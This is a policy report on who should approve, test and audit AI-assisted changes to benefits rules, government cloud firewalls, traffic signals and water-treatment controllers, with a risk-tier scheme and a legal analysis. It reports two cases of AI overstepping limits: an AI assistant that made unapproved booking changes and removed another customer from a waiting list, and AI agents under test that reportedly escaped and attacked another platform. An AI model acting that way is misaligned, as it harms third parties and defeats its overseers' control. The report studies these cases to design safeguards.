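# Approving, auditing and appealing AI-assisted changes to government systems, city systems and industrial control

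## What an AI-assisted change is and who is involved

In an AI-assisted change, an AI system proposes, drafts or carries out a change to the code, configuration, settings or rules of a live system. A live system is one that people already depend on, such as a benefits website, a government data centre, a city's traffic lights or the pumps of a waterworks. The organisations that run such systems had procedures for changing them long before AI, because a change that looks right can still stop a service or hurt someone. Most of the difficulty with AI-assisted changes arises because those procedures were designed for changes that people write, at the pace people write them.

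The definition covers changes to a system, so it leaves out much of what governments do with AI, such as handling individual cases. An AI agent is software that works through a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering questions. An agent that renews one shopkeeper's trade licence is handling a case, because the rules for renewing licences stay the same. If it shortens the list of documents that every shopkeeper must upload, it is changing the system. A mistake in a single case hurts one applicant, but a mistake in a rule is repeated in every case until somebody notices it.

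A change involves several parties. The operator is the organisation, or its staff on duty, that runs the system and is accountable for its safe operation. A government system also has an accountable official, a named public servant who answers for the system and approves changes within delegated limits. Suppliers write much of the software and often host it. Auditors review the record afterwards. The people affected, such as drivers, claimants and water users, seldom know that anything has changed. The AI system does some of the work but cannot be held accountable for it. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), took that view in remarks reported in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, saying that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

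### How a change normally reaches a live system

A change starts when someone requests it and gives a reason. Specialists then assess what else it would affect and what it could break, usually with the help of tests. An approver accepts or refuses it. Staff release the approved change into the live system and check whether it did what they expected. If it did not, they roll it back, which means returning the system to its last known good state.

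The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2019 update), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a fuller version for federal agencies. An agency's written procedure should specify how staff request and approve changes, how rigorously they analyse the effect on security, and what they must test before release. It should name a group that approves changes, often called a configuration control board, and list what that group needs to see, such as a test plan, a schedule and results. It should also limit who can make changes and when, provide for rollback, and require a review after release to confirm that staff implemented the change as approved. NIST's related control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, adds privacy to the analysis and requires the agency to document its decisions and keep the records for a set time.

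Rollback comes last in the sequence, but it has to be planned before approval. An approver who does not know how staff would undo a change cannot judge how much harm a mistake could do. NIST wrote its guide for the security of information systems, so its impact analysis will catch a change that exposes a database. But the operator has to bring in a chemist to judge whether a dose of chlorine is safe, or a lawyer to judge whether a ground for stopping someone's benefits is lawful.

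Not every change takes the whole route. Three kinds matter here:

- **Routine changes** are frequent and well understood, and the operator approves them in advance as a class. NIST's examples include security patches from vendors, updated antivirus signatures and the replacement of defective parts. Staff still test and document each one.
- **Ordinary changes** go through every step individually.
- **Emergency changes** cannot wait for the normal schedule, for instance a fix for a critical flaw. NIST asks for faster review and approval in these cases.

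An emergency change with a quick approval is still an approved change. NIST deals separately with changes that somebody made outside the process, which need analysis, testing and approval after the fact. Emergency changes can easily start to bypass the process, and an AI tool that finds flaws quickly will produce many changes that are arguably urgent. The operator therefore needs a definition of "emergency" that does not depend on the tool's own rating. A control from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, helps by covering who needs to be consulted, give approval and be notified for both routine and urgent changes.

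NIST also allows some actions to skip change control, and the list of these exemptions usually gets too little scrutiny. It typically includes creating, updating and removing user accounts. That is reasonable at the rate a help desk works, but an AI agent with the same rights could create thousands of accounts without a change request. An operator should reread the list before giving an agent access to a system.

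### What AI alters in each of its three roles

AI can advise on a change, draft it, or carry it out.

When AI advises, it points to a problem or recommends a remedy, and a person writes the change. This use of AI disrupts the normal process least. The person has to understand the change well enough to write it, which is itself a check, although few procedures list it as one. However, people may submit many more requests, and the reasons they give now rest on analysis they did not do themselves. An assessor has to ask which data the recommendation came from and whether anyone would have believed it if a junior colleague had made it.

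When AI drafts a change, it writes the code, the network rule or the table of signal timings itself. This removes the check just described, because the requester may have typed one sentence and be unable to explain the result. The same system may also have written the reasons and the tests in the change file, the set of documents that goes before the approver. If the AI misunderstood the task, its tests can contain the same mistake and pass. Independent testing and review therefore have to replace the check that the author's knowledge used to provide. Reviewers also have to work under pressure, because a draft that takes a minute to produce may take an afternoon to read, and changes pile up waiting for approval.

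When AI carries out a change, it applies the change to the live system using its own access rights. A person can still approve each change beforehand, or the operator can grant a standing permission, which is advance approval for a defined class of changes. Under a standing permission, people have to make most of their judgements before any particular change exists, including which settings the AI can change, how far it can change them and what will stop it. The AI works so quickly that it may have made several hundred more changes by the time someone checks the next morning. It also needs its own account, because if it uses an engineer's login, the record will show that the engineer made the change.

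These roles depend on the particular change, not the product. The same tool can advise in March and carry out changes in April because an administrator enabled a setting. Enabling that setting is itself a change to a live system, and probably the one that most needs an approver.

### Four settings and four example changes

A role that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another. Four settings recur in this report, and they differ in physical danger, how quickly a change takes effect, who bears the consequences and how far anyone can reverse them. Staff can restore an old value in minutes almost anywhere, but doing so may not undo the consequences.

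Each setting comes with an example. All four examples are invented, figures included, and later sections work their procedures on them.

**Government digital services** are the websites, databases and decision rules through which people deal with the state. A new rule can affect every matching case at the next payment run, and the people affected may have no savings. In the example, an AI system drafts *a new rule for suspending benefit payments*. If a claimant's address differs between two government records for more than 30 days, payment stops until the claimant explains. Previously, a caseworker wrote to the claimant before stopping payment. The agency could withdraw the rule in an hour and repay the money within a week, but neither would undo an eviction. According to Gulf News, Al Olama calls any agent decision that affects a person's livelihood "a red line". An AI that suspended payments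 by itself would clearly cross it. It is less clear whether an AI crosses it by only drafting the rule, for an official to sign and ordinary software to apply, though the effect on the claimant is the same.

**A sovereign cloud** is a cloud service arranged so that a state, or an operator it chooses, keeps legal and practical control over data and operations. Changes there take effect in seconds and can affect many agencies at once. The direct physical danger is small unless the cloud hosts something like ambulance dispatch. The example is *a firewall rule in a government cloud*, a firewall being a filter that allows or blocks network connections. A nightly report keeps failing because one server cannot reach a health agency's database, so an AI system drafts a rule to allow the connection. The rule works, but it admits a whole range of addresses when only one was needed. Deleting the rule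 closes the gap, but no one can take back data that an intruder has already copied, and the patients concerned would have had no way of seeing the risk.

**Smart-city systems** use sensors and software to run shared services such as traffic, street lighting and parking. In this example, an AI system calculates *new green times at 40 road junctions* for the morning peak and can load them itself. The new times take effect at the next signal cycle and affect anyone passing through. Signal controllers normally include a separate safeguard against conflicting greens, so a bad timing plan should not send two streams of cars into each other. The more likely harms are less direct, such as too little time for a slow walker to cross or a queue that blocks the exit of a fire station. Restoring the old plan ends the congestion but does not undo any injuries that have already happened.

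**Industrial control** is where a change can injure people most directly, and cyber-security agencies of several allied countries have issued separate guidance on AI for it. It runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The main device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the control program of a machine or process, reading sensors and setting pumps or valves many times a second. Engineers usually describe an industrial network as a stack of levels. Sensors, pumps and valves are at the bottom, with the PLCs above them. The next level has the supervisory computers and screens staff use to watch the plant. Above that are the systems that plan and record work for the whole site, and at the top is the office network, which connects to the internet. AI tools tend to run in the upper levels,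 where the data and computing power are. The physical danger is at the bottom, so it matters how a proposed change gets there and who can block it.

The example is *a higher upper limit for chlorine dosing at a water works*. An AI system studies a year of readings and advises raising the PLC's maximum dose from 1.5 to 2.5 milligrams per litre, so that the plant can cope with dirtier water after storms. A control engineer would write the change. At first it has no effect, because the plant doses well below either limit, and a check straight after release would find everything normal. But the change removes a safeguard that matters only when a faulty sensor reads too low and the PLC keeps adding chlorine to compensate. By the time someone notices the fault, the overdosed water may already be in the mains, and resetting the limit will not remove it.

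### The scale: the UAE's plan for half of government

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the plan aims to lower operating costs, raise productivity and speed up services by redesigning policies and procedures around what AI can do. Much of this concerns handling cases, but Sheikh Mohammed also expects AI to "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time", which means carrying out changes in the strict sense. He added that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards, which gives them a personal reason to want changes approved quickly.

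In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for conversion and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The government also launched its first four agents, according to the office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. One supports procurement teams, one helps with tax audits, and one finds information for staff who serve the public. The fourth is a technical support agent that manages IT services and assists technical teams, and it is the only one that comes close to changing live systems.

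The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs has since asked federal entities to pick a service or process to redesign around agentic AI and launch within 90 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. In August the project's national committee issued a design guide whose principles include obtaining a customer's consent before an agent acts. On 22 October the government opened a laboratory where entities develop, test and approve agentic services before launch, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. Al Olama has said the 50% figure came from a mapping of all government services. Officials found some tolerance for AI in about 70% of the services and set aside the other 30% because they judged the risk of a mistake too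 high.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, along with FedAI, a shared sovereign platform on which federal entities will build and run agents. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the government wants to have at least 90% of its agentic AI models and systems inside secure government infrastructure and to at least halve the time it spends on operations and on drawing up strategies. It also wants its work to become 90% better in quality and accuracy, but the announcement gives no baseline for that figure, and it is hard to see how an auditor would test it.

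The wording of the main target has also softened, from agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" in April to a transition to models "supported by" agentic AI in November. An assistant that only advises could satisfy the November version. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, had already said that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones, but that trust and accountability still constrain full autonomy in complex areas.

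The government had deployed around 140 AI assistants by the start of December, according to WAM's *UAE builds future through innovation, infrastructure development* (2026). Neither that article nor the November strategy announcement gives the share of federal services the programme has already converted. Firmer numbers come from individual emirates, whose services are not federal. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority announced that it had turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services" in under 90 days, WAM reported. Thirteen of those 16 rely on a single framework for reconciling payments, which partly explains the speed but also means that one faulty change to the framework could affect all thirteen services at once.

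## Who has the authority to approve a change

An approval has legal force only if the person giving it has the power to do so. For a government system, that power starts with the legislature, which makes the law the system applies and gives a minister powers to carry it out. The minister answers to the legislature for how the department uses those powers. Below the minister, the accountable official approves changes up to a set limit, and the operator's staff approve smaller ones. Nobody can pass down more power than they hold, so an official who may not stop a benefit without hearing from the claimant cannot approve software that stops benefits that way. A supplier is outside this chain. Its contract lets it work on the system but not decide what risks the public should bear.

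Privately run infrastructure has a different chain of authority. A water company controls its pumps because it owns the plant and holds a licence, and its board is accountable for how it uses them. A minister can intervene only where a statute allows it. Many systems mix public and private control. For example, a city council may own the traffic lights while a contractor runs them. The two then need to agree in the contract which changes the contractor can approve alone.

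### Why an official can act for a minister and an AI system cannot

Ministers hold far more legal powers than they could use in person, so British law lets officials use those powers under the Carltona doctrine, named after a 1943 Court of Appeal case about a food factory. An official had requisitioned the factory on behalf of the Commissioners of Works, and its owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter himself. The court held that when a responsible official uses a minister's power, the law treats the act as the minister's own. It reasoned that "public business could not be carried on if that were not the case" (quoted in Illingworth's *Medieval institutions*, an essay published by the Bar Council). The minister has therefore not legally delegated the power, and still answers to Parliament for what the official did.

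A minister must exercise some powers personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the law required the Secretary of State's own decision. Illingworth argues that the ruling leaves the doctrine that officials can act for ministers "dangerously uncertain" and may paralyse decision-making in parts of the civil service. Anyone approving a change that rests on a statutory power should check whether the statute names a particular person.

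Whether Carltona could also cover a machine is a newer question. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) says no one can assume that a minister's authority extends to an automated system, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to software. A lecture does not bind any court, but his caution fits the reason for the doctrine. An official can act for a minister because the minister can question, overrule or dismiss that official, and Parliament can then question the minister. An AI system holds no office and has no legal personality, so it cannot take responsibility for anything. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, also concludes that there are serious difficulties in applying the doctrine to automated decisions.

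A legislature can solve the problem by statute, and some have. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 allows a computer program's decision to stand as the agency's own. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which predates large language models, permits computers to be used in benefit decisions. But Counsel, a barristers' magazine, points out that the section assumes a human is responsible for operating the computers, and that a fully automated process with little oversight may fall outside it.

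The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes data-protection limits on fully automated decisions, except where they use especially sensitive personal data, but it does not give agencies any new powers. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that these decisions must still comply with equality law and administrative law. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms to Parliament, has made automated decisions by public bodies one of its new projects.

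Most AI-assisted changes don't raise this problem. When AI only advises or drafts, a person still uses whatever power the change needs, and Sales accepts that legal authority may not be a significant issue. He sees more doubt where a person is "over the loop" and takes no part in individual decisions, which is the position of anyone who has granted a standing permission. That doubt matters a great deal for suspended benefits but hardly at all for the green times at 40 junctions, because a timing plan does not settle anyone's legal entitlements.

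The content of a change can also put it beyond an approver's power. Where a statute gives an agency discretion, the agency must remain willing to consider unusual cases. Failing to do so is known as fettering its discretion. The example benefits rule stops payment automatically. If the statute permits but does not require the agency to suspend payment, someone must be able to decide against it, for example because the claimant is in hospital. An official cannot lawfully approve the rule until it allows for such decisions, however well the software has performed in testing. Sales suggests that in such cases the agency may have to limit AI to flagging cases for a person to decide.

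### The letter that was not a decision

Even an official with full authority may fail to make a decision, as an Australian tax case showed. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template, and a computer generated and sent a letter that the officer had not read. The letter recorded the office's agreement to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

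In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that the tax office's letter naturally read as saying that the payment would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel that much. Pintarich tried and failed to take the case to the High Court, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

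Pintarich involved a letter template and no AI. Both sides agreed that the tax office had to make a decision before it could cancel any interest, and the majority accepted that their general test might not suit every legal question. The case therefore does not prove that every automated decision is void.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the majority's test was becoming outdated because agencies already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article on the case, also argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". Kerr has the better argument on fairness, since the majority allowed an agency to benefit from its own officer's failure to read a letter, but only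 the majority's view counts as precedent.

An official who clicks "approve" on 60 AI-drafted changes without opening them is in much the same position as the officer in Hobart. If one of those changes uses a statutory power, an Australian court might find that no one made a decision, and the agency might not learn this until a claimant sues. British law may create a similar problem for different reasons. Sales says that using an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. An approval log that records only names and times would not prove any of these things.

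### What ministers can order in critical infrastructure

Ministers have some powers over infrastructure they do not run, but mostly to require or forbid actions for security reasons. These powers do not give ministers a general role in approving changes.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is among the most explicit laws on this question. Under section 32, the minister can direct the owner or operator of a critical asset to do something, or stop doing it, to reduce a security risk. Before giving a direction, the minister must have an adverse assessment from the security service, try to negotiate in good faith, and be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could deal with the risk. A minister could plausibly use this power to make a water company remove an AI tool supplied by a hostile state, but using it to set the upper limit for chlorine would be far outside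 its purpose.

Another part of the Act lets the head of the department direct an operator to take specific action in a serious incident, once the minister has authorised it. The minister must be satisfied, among other things, that the operator is unwilling or unable to respond properly and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. As a last resort in a cyber incident, the Australian Signals Directorate can step in, but only if the prime minister and the defence minister agree. Parliament clearly expected operators to refuse some requests, because it made unwillingness one of the grounds for a direction.

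Britain's version, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is still before Parliament. It would update the 2018 regulations that cover essential services such as energy, transport, water and health. It would also extend them to larger data centres, with Ofcom, the communications regulator, as their operational regulator, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. As introduced in November 2025, it would let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations where national security requires it. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and that it entered the Lords the next day.

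The government has since tried to extend its reach to suppliers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August it proposed further measures, including a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, warned that a new referral scheme could force companies to get clearance from the Cabinet Office before they sign technology contracts. That would give the government a say in which AI supplier a water company chooses, but still not in how the company uses the product.

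AI agents became part of the debate after a group being tested at OpenAI escaped in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene when an AI model malfunctions or is used as a weapon. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. On 12 October, the government announced that it would explore stronger protection for essential services against AI risks and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later, it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

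The resulting clause is narrow. Miller writes in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece, that it allows the government to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller's firm, HelmGuard, monitors its own agents. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. MPs were still debating the Bill with the Lords' AI clause in it, so it was not yet law. Investigating an incident may help the next operator, but it gives nobody the power to stop a bad change before it is made.

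### Boards, high-risk AI and waivers

Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's directive on the cyber security of essential services, requires member states to make the management bodies of covered organisations approve cyber-security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of these bodies must take training, and the state must be able to hold them liable when their organisation breaks the rules on those measures. For public bodies, national law on the liability of officials and elected politicians still applies. British law has no close equivalent yet, though Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the Lords debated liability for senior executives during the Bill's committee stage.

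Under Article 20, directors approve the arrangements under which others approve individual changes, including whether an AI agent can have write access to industrial controllers. A board that learns of such access only after an incident will struggle to show that it approved or oversaw those arrangements. The duty covers only cyber security, so the board needs a separate process for safety decisions such as the chlorine limit.

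The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system used in critical infrastructure as high-risk if its provider, usually the company that developed it, intends it to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is, roughly, one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

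The four example changes show how uneven the coverage is:

- **The firewall rule** probably falls outside the category, because lawmakers meant to exclude components used only for cyber security.
- **The green times** are a harder case. The operator could argue that a separate device already prevents conflicting greens, but a regulator could answer that a timing plan can still leave a slow walker in the road.
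- **The chlorine limit** is the strongest candidate. A control engineer writes the change, which may count against high-risk status, yet the setting in question is itself a safeguard.
- **The benefits rule** belongs under a different heading, for AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits or to reduce or revoke them. An AI system that drafts a rule for ordinary software to apply may escape it.

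An operator that puts a general-purpose AI tool to a high-risk use can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties, however the supplier labelled the tool. Organisations that use high-risk AI must also keep records and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act leaves each organisation to decide who approves a particular change.

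In the US federal government, an agency's chief AI officer can waive safeguards for a specific high-impact AI system. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these systems, such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. To waive one or more of these practices, the officer must first determine in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must track each waiver and report it to the budget office.

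A project team or a supplier therefore cannot grant itself a waiver. But the chief AI officer also has the job of promoting AI in the agency, which makes it awkward for that officer to judge whether a safeguard is getting in the way. The memorandum replaced one that was barely a year old and could be replaced as quickly, so an agency should confirm that the memorandum is still in force before relying on a waiver.

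### Who approves what in the UAE programme

The UAE has named the officials at the top of the approval chain for its agentic AI programme. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that drives it, according to Dubai Media Office. The Cabinet approves the overall strategy and the packages of services to convert. Each federal ministry and entity has an implementation team, led by a minister or agency head, that oversees deployment, digital infrastructure and internal operations and develops the measures of success, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*.

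The government's new laboratory covers approval before launch, but the announcements do not specify who approves changes to a service that is already running, what limits apply to that person, or whether anyone can refuse a change that the implementation team wants. They also leave open whether an agent's decision has legal force of its own or needs an official to adopt it. Al Olama stated that the deploying institution is responsible for harm, but this does not establish whose approval an engineer needs before making a change. The government may well have internal rules on these questions, and an outside auditor would need to see them before judging whether a given change was properly approved.

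The published structure also creates a conflict of interest. The minister or agency head who leads a team is responsible for safe deployment, but the government assesses ministers and directors general partly on speed. The power to refuse a change would be safer with someone who is not assessed on speed.

### Should ministers approve changes themselves?

The first argument for ministerial approval is accountability. Voters can remove a government, and a legislature can summon a minister, but neither has much power over a water company's control engineer. Some changes also involve choices that no technical test can settle, such as how many honest claimants may lose a payment so that the agency can stop a given amount of fraud. If an official or a supplier makes that choice without telling anyone, the person the legislature put in charge has managed to "shuffle off responsibility", as Sales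 says of improper delegation.

The other good argument is that some risks cross organisations. The team that runs the failing report in the firewall example wants the connection opened, and it will not suffer if an intruder copies the health agency's patient data. Similarly, 13 Dubai utility services share a payments framework, and each service's manager can judge a change to it only from the point of view of that service. Somebody has to be able to weigh all the risks together and pay for a safer alternative, and within government that person is often a minister.

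Requiring a minister to approve every change would cause delays. If AI drafts 50 changes a day and the minister spends ten minutes on each, approval takes more than eight hours. Security patches would wait while attackers exploited the flaw. The minister would more likely sign without reading. That would recreate the problem in Pintarich at a higher level, and English courts have criticised a Home Secretary for acting as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. A minister's signature can also make a change less safe, because engineers may check less carefully if they know that someone more senior will sign.

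Ministers regularly take technical decisions on advice, so a lack of technical knowledge does not by itself rule out giving them the authority to approve changes. Advice works when the question is broad enough to explain, such as whether a city should accept longer traffic queues to give pedestrians more time to cross. It does not help much with judging whether one line of a firewall rule admits too many addresses.

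Political pressure on safety is the most serious worry. A minister may have promised a launch date, face angry drivers, or want the water back on before the weekend, and an engineer who reports to that minister knows it. Moving approval to the operator does not remove the pressure, since companies have deadlines and shareholders too, but it lets someone reject a change without overruling the minister.

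### Ministers set the limits and operators approve the changes

The workable compromise is for ministers to approve limits and accept named risks, while operators approve individual changes within those limits. Operators can also refuse any change on safety grounds. Where a city or company runs the system, its council or board takes the minister's role. NIS2 uses the same division for company boards.

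| Example change | What the minister, council or board approves | What the operator approves or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule | Whether payment can stop before the claimant has replied, and which exceptions apply | Whether the software applies exactly that policy |
| Firewall rule | Which kinds of outside access to health data are acceptable | The specific addresses and connection |
| Green times | Minimum crossing times and clear exits for fire stations | The timing plan for each junction |
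| Chlorine limit | The water-quality standard and the acceptable level of risk | The controller's upper limit and its protection against faulty sensors |

The compromise works best when the limit can be stated as a number or a plain condition. It is least useful for the benefits rule, because most of that change is policy. Once the minister has decided when payment can stop and who is exempt, the operator has only the implementation left to approve. Changes to rules about people will therefore reach ministers more often than changes to machines will. Canada's rules on automated decisions similarly require higher-level approval as the impact on people grows.

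A limit can also be too broad. "Improve traffic flow while maintaining safety" would permit almost any timing plan and leave the operator to guess what the council had accepted. Limiting the size of each change does not limit the total. If an operator may raise the chlorine limit by 0.2 milligrams per litre at a time, five approvals take it from 1.5 to 2.5 without anyone considering the full increase. The minister or board should set an overall limit as well as a limit on each change, and someone other than the AI system should decide whether a proposed change is within those limits.

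The right to refuse needs protection too. An operator that loses its contract for refusing a change, or an engineer who loses a promotion, is unlikely to refuse again. In British government, if a minister insists on spending that a department's most senior official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction. The minister then takes responsibility for the decision, and the department normally publishes the direction. A similar procedure would suit disputes over the cost or timing of a change.

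A minister's letter would not suit a dispute over safety, because it does not protect people from drinking overdosed water. In such a dispute, the change should stay blocked until an independent engineer or the safety regulator has reviewed it. In an emergency, a minister may still have a statutory power to order action, as in Australia. A minister who uses that power should put the order in writing and state which of the operator's safety objections it overrides, so that the staff on duty know what they have to do.

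## Sorting changes by risk and matching them to an approver

After a minister or board sets limits, the operator decides how closely to check each change within them. Operators sort changes into change tiers, or risk classes, because they don't have enough engineers to test a spelling correction as thoroughly as a new chlorine limit, and treating a new chlorine limit as routine could hurt someone. The tier determines which tests a change needs, who must approve it and how long they have to decide.

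### Four questions

In the procedure proposed here, an assessor scores each change from 1 to 4 on four questions. The boundaries are suggestions, and each operator should adapt them to its own system.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst plausible result? | Annoyance only | A loss of money, time or service that the operator can make good | A serious loss that it can only partly make good, such as leaked health records | Death, serious injury or loss of a home |
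| How many people or sites does it reach? | One person or machine | One site, or fewer than 100 people | Several sites, or up to 100,000 people | A whole region or country |
| How long does reversal take? | Minutes, by staff on duty | Up to a day, or it needs someone outside the team | Up to a week | Longer, or nobody knows how |
| Would a fault be noticed? | At once | Within days, through routine checks or complaints | Only through an audit or by chance | Probably not until someone suffers serious harm |

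"Plausible" includes ordinary trouble, such as a faulty sensor or an intruder, but excludes freak coincidences. The assessor can count on a safeguard only if it works independently of the AI and the change does not alter it. The first question covers permanent harm, and the third covers how long people stay exposed to the fault or go without the service.

A small case from Australia shows why the assessor has to consider people who never asked for the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not put that customer back.

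The user got the booking they had asked for, but a stranger lost a place and had no reason to check the list. Gym staff could perhaps have restored the place, but only if they found out before the class began. An assessor should therefore ask who can reverse a change and how they would learn that they need to, because the software that made the change may not have the access to undo it. The removal would score 2 for harm, 1 for reach, 2 for reversal and 2 for noticing. Those scores are enough to require a person's approval beforehand, in line with ASD's advice to have a person review agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

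### Why the worst score decides

A change's tier is the highest of its four scores, except that a change that could cause nothing worse than annoyance stays in tier 1 however many people it reaches. Without this exception, correcting a misspelt word on a national website would need a minister's approval.

Averaging the scores would hide the most serious dangers. Suppose a new setting on one machine could kill the person who works at it. The change scores 4 for harm but 1 on the other three measures, because it puts one person at risk, staff can restore the old setting in minutes and anyone would notice the accident. Its average is 1.75. A traffic plan that could cause only long queues at 40 junctions might score 2, 3, 1 and 1, which also averages 1.75, so an approver who saw only the averages could not tell which change might kill someone.

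The drawback is that more changes go to senior people, who may start signing without reading if they get too many. Redesigning a change so that it deserves a lower score is a better way to reduce their load than giving harm extra weight in an average. The weighted average would also send them fewer changes, and it would catch the dangerous machine, but it could still miss a moderately harmful fault that nobody would detect for a year.

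### What each tier requires

| Tier | Tests | Approver | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated checks and a working rollback | The supervisor on duty | Same working day |
| 2 | As tier 1, plus a trial on a copy of the system | The manager responsible for the system, if someone else requested the change | 3 working days |
| 3 | As tier 2, plus simulated faults, a rehearsed rollback and a check by a specialist from outside the team | The operator's head of operations or, for a government system, the accountable official | 10 working days |
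| 4 | As tier 3, plus an independent safety, security or legal review | The minister, council or board accepts the named risk, then the tier 3 approver decides on the change itself | As long as the independent review takes |

If the approver doesn't answer before the time runs out, the change lapses and the requester has to submit it again. In an emergency, the operator shortens the wait but keeps the change in the same tier, so each approver needs a deputy whom staff can reach at night. Tier 1 changes are also the best suited to a standing permission.

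Tier 4 keeps the division of work between ministers and operators, so the operator does not need to ask again about a risk the minister has already accepted as part of an approved limit.

### The four example changes

Each set of scores below follows the order of the questions: harm, reach, reversal, noticing.

| Change | Scores as drafted | Tier | Safer version | New scores | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
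| Benefits rule | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | Software flags the mismatch, and a caseworker writes to the claimant before deciding | 2, 3, 2, 2 | 3 |
| Firewall rule | 3, 3, 1, 4 | 4 | Only the one server can connect, and it can read only the totals in the report | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Green times | 4, 3, 1, 2 | 4 | The signal controllers enforce minimum crossing times and keep fire-station exits clear | 2, 3, 1, 1 | 3 |
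| Chlorine limit | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 4 | The dose can exceed 1.5 milligrams per litre only when two independent sensors agree | 2, 3, 3, 1 | 3 |

All four changes start in tier 4, for different reasons. The benefits rule is there because a claimant could lose a home. The firewall rule is there because an intruder could use it unnoticed, even though staff could delete it in minutes. The green times could lead to a slow walker being injured, even though the old plan can be restored at the next signal cycle. The chlorine limit would look harmless until a sensor failed. A chemist should confirm its harm score, and if water at the new limit proved safe to drink, the first and last scores would both fall.

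These examples are more dangerous than most changes an operator will see, because each contains a risk that its drafter missed. A correction to a help page would go in tier 1, and a routine software update for a single office would go in tier 2.

The safer versions are different changes, so the assessor scores them from scratch. The lower score for the green times depends on the controllers enforcing the crossing times, and somebody has to test that they do. Similarly, two chlorine sensors are not independent if the same dirt can block both.

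### Canada's four levels for decisions about people

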